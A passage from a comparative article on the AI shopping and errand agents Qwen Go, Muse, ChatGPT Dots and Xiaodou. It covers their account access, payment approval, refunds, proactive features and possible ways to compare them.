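| Accounts it reaches | Taobao, Damai, Amap and Quark; others unclear | Services the user connects, such as email, and websites | Services the user connects, such as email, and websites with saved logins | Douyin, Feishu, calendar, health data |
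| Can it pay? | No, it leaves the order unpaid | Yes, after approval | Yes, after approval, in the US only | It can place orders after approval; payment method unknown |
| Does it phone others? | Yes | Partly; Meta tested human callers | Unknown | Yes, certain businesses only |
| Price | Free quota; membership from about RMB 19 a month | Free for most uses; paid plans | From $20 a month, within ChatGPT Plus | Free quota; further price unknown |
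| Countries | China; others unknown | US and Canada; others unknown | Worldwide, where OpenAI offers ChatGPT | China; others unknown |
| Availability | Calls open to all; cloud devices probably by invitation | Open to adults | Open to subscribers | By invitation, reportedly on iPhone only |

The entry on Muse's calls is based on a September Reuters report, cited by 凤凰网科技, that Meta had tested having human staff handle some of them. It is unknown whether Meta still does this. The iPhone restriction is less certain than the rest of the Xiaodou column because its source is an automatically generated brief on DoNews.

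Few people can choose among all four. OpenAI has long not offered ChatGPT in mainland China, and Muse started in North America. For someone in Shanghai, Xiaodou is the only practical alternative to Qwen Go among the other three, and it requires an invitation.

### Owning the shop or reaching outside accounts

Alibaba and OpenAI both use a price-drop refund as an example, and the two cases show the difference well. Qwen Go got the RMB 52 wok refund through Taobao's own price-protection function. In OpenAI's *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT*, a Dot notices that a television the user bought a few weeks ago is now $300 cheaper, checks the shop's price-match policy, and starts a refund request once the user approves.

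Qwen Go had the easier job because Alibaba owns the shop, sets the refund rule and is unlikely to block its own assistant. 硬AI also sees a business advantage, because Alibaba covers every stage from the user's request to the order.

The Dot has to deal with a shop that has no obligation to OpenAI, but it isn't limited to one shop. If the user connects an inbox, it can check purchases there for price drops (Keverenge, 2026, *OpenAI brings its always-on Dots AI agents to ChatGPT Plus users worldwide*). A receipt shows what the user paid, so the Dot can spot a possible refund without logging in to the shop. This should work less well in China, where shopping apps keep most order records inside the app.

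Outside shops can also turn an agent away. Amazon began blocking Muse less than two weeks after Muse launched. OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Wallet* (2026) tells businesses that they need to avoid accidentally blocking agents, but that advice does little about shops that block them on purpose. The television example is also a company's description of what a Dot will do, while the wok refund comes from a user who reported receiving the money.

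Alibaba hasn't made full use of its position yet, since the November tester still had to log in to Damai by hand. Qwen Go's Chrome browser could in principle reach as many websites as Muse or a Dot, but nobody has publicly shown it completing errands on them.

The better approach depends on where someone shops. A person who buys nearly everything on Taobao loses little by using an assistant that works only there, but someone who also uses JD.com and Pinduoduo has more to gain from one that works with all three.

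ByteDance has a different kind of information, since Douyin records what people watch and buy and Feishu stores their work documents. That suits Xiaodou to jobs like planning a video or finding a forgotten task, though it can't access everything even in ByteDance's own apps. In the 凤凰网科技 test, it could read the likes on the reporter's Douyin posts but not the number of views.

### Finishing a purchase

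Muse and Dots can both make purchases, with restrictions. A Dot shows the user the items and the total, then completes the purchase once the user has chosen a card and approved with a security check, such as a face or fingerprint scan. The shop receives a payment token instead of the card details (Steele, 2026, *OpenAI rolls out ChatGPT Wallet to let Dots AI agents make purchases*). Muse can pay through Link, a service from the payments company Stripe that creates a single-use card number. Link also covers eligible purchases against loss, damage and price drops.

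With Qwen Go, the user opens Taobao, finds the waiting order and pays for it. A person therefore approves each purchase with all three assistants, so the difference between those that can pay and those that can't is smaller than it sounds. An assistant that can pay helps most at an unfamiliar shop, where the buyer would otherwise have to type in a card number and an address. Taobao customers usually have both saved, so paying for Qwen Go's order themselves takes a few taps.

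None of these arrangements solves the problem of concert tickets that sell out in two minutes. For example, if a Dot finds a seat while its user is asleep, it still has to wait for the user's fingerprint before buying it.

The gap could soon widen. Steele reports that OpenAI expects to let users delegate more of the purchase over time. An assistant that could spend up to $50 without asking would be much more convenient for groceries, but a mistake or a prompt injection could cost the user money before anyone noticed. Alibaba could probably offer something similar through Alipay, but it does not seem to have announced plans to.

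### Acting without being asked

Muse, Dots and Xiaodou are meant to remember things about their users and suggest tasks unprompted. Meta's example is an assistant that remembers friends' dietary restrictions before it sends dinner invitations. Qwen Go can repeat a task on a schedule, but in nearly all its published cases the user asked first, so it may miss a refund that the user never thought to look for.

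Unprompted help also causes errors. After the 凤凰网科技 reporter connected Feishu, Xiaodou searched the files and warned that a research project still lacked five important images. The reporter was impressed at first, but the project was already finished and Xiaodou had relied on an old document. Xiaodou suggested marking finished work and regularly clearing old memories, and the reporter wondered why an assistant needed so much management. Qwen Go avoids most of this trouble because it waits for instructions.

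### Which one works best?

The journalists who tried Qwen Go and Xiaodou separately gave them different tasks, so their tests don't show how the two compare. Android Authority has published a hands-on with Muse and Dots, but it doesn't cover either Chinese assistant.

OpenAI introduced a test called LifeVal in November. It covers errands such as booking classes, ordering groceries and unsubscribing from email lists, so it could in theory be used to compare these assistants. OpenAI has used it to compare the cost of its own models, but there don't seem to be published scores for Qwen Go, Muse or Xiaodou.

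Testing all four together would be hard, because a fair shopping task for Qwen Go needs Taobao and a fair one for Dots needs American shops. Two smaller tests would be more practical. A tester in the US could give Muse and Dots the same shopping list and compare the final prices, the time and the number of questions each one asked. In China, a tester could take 40 similar restaurants, have Qwen Go call a random half and Xiaodou the other half, and check how many answers each got right.
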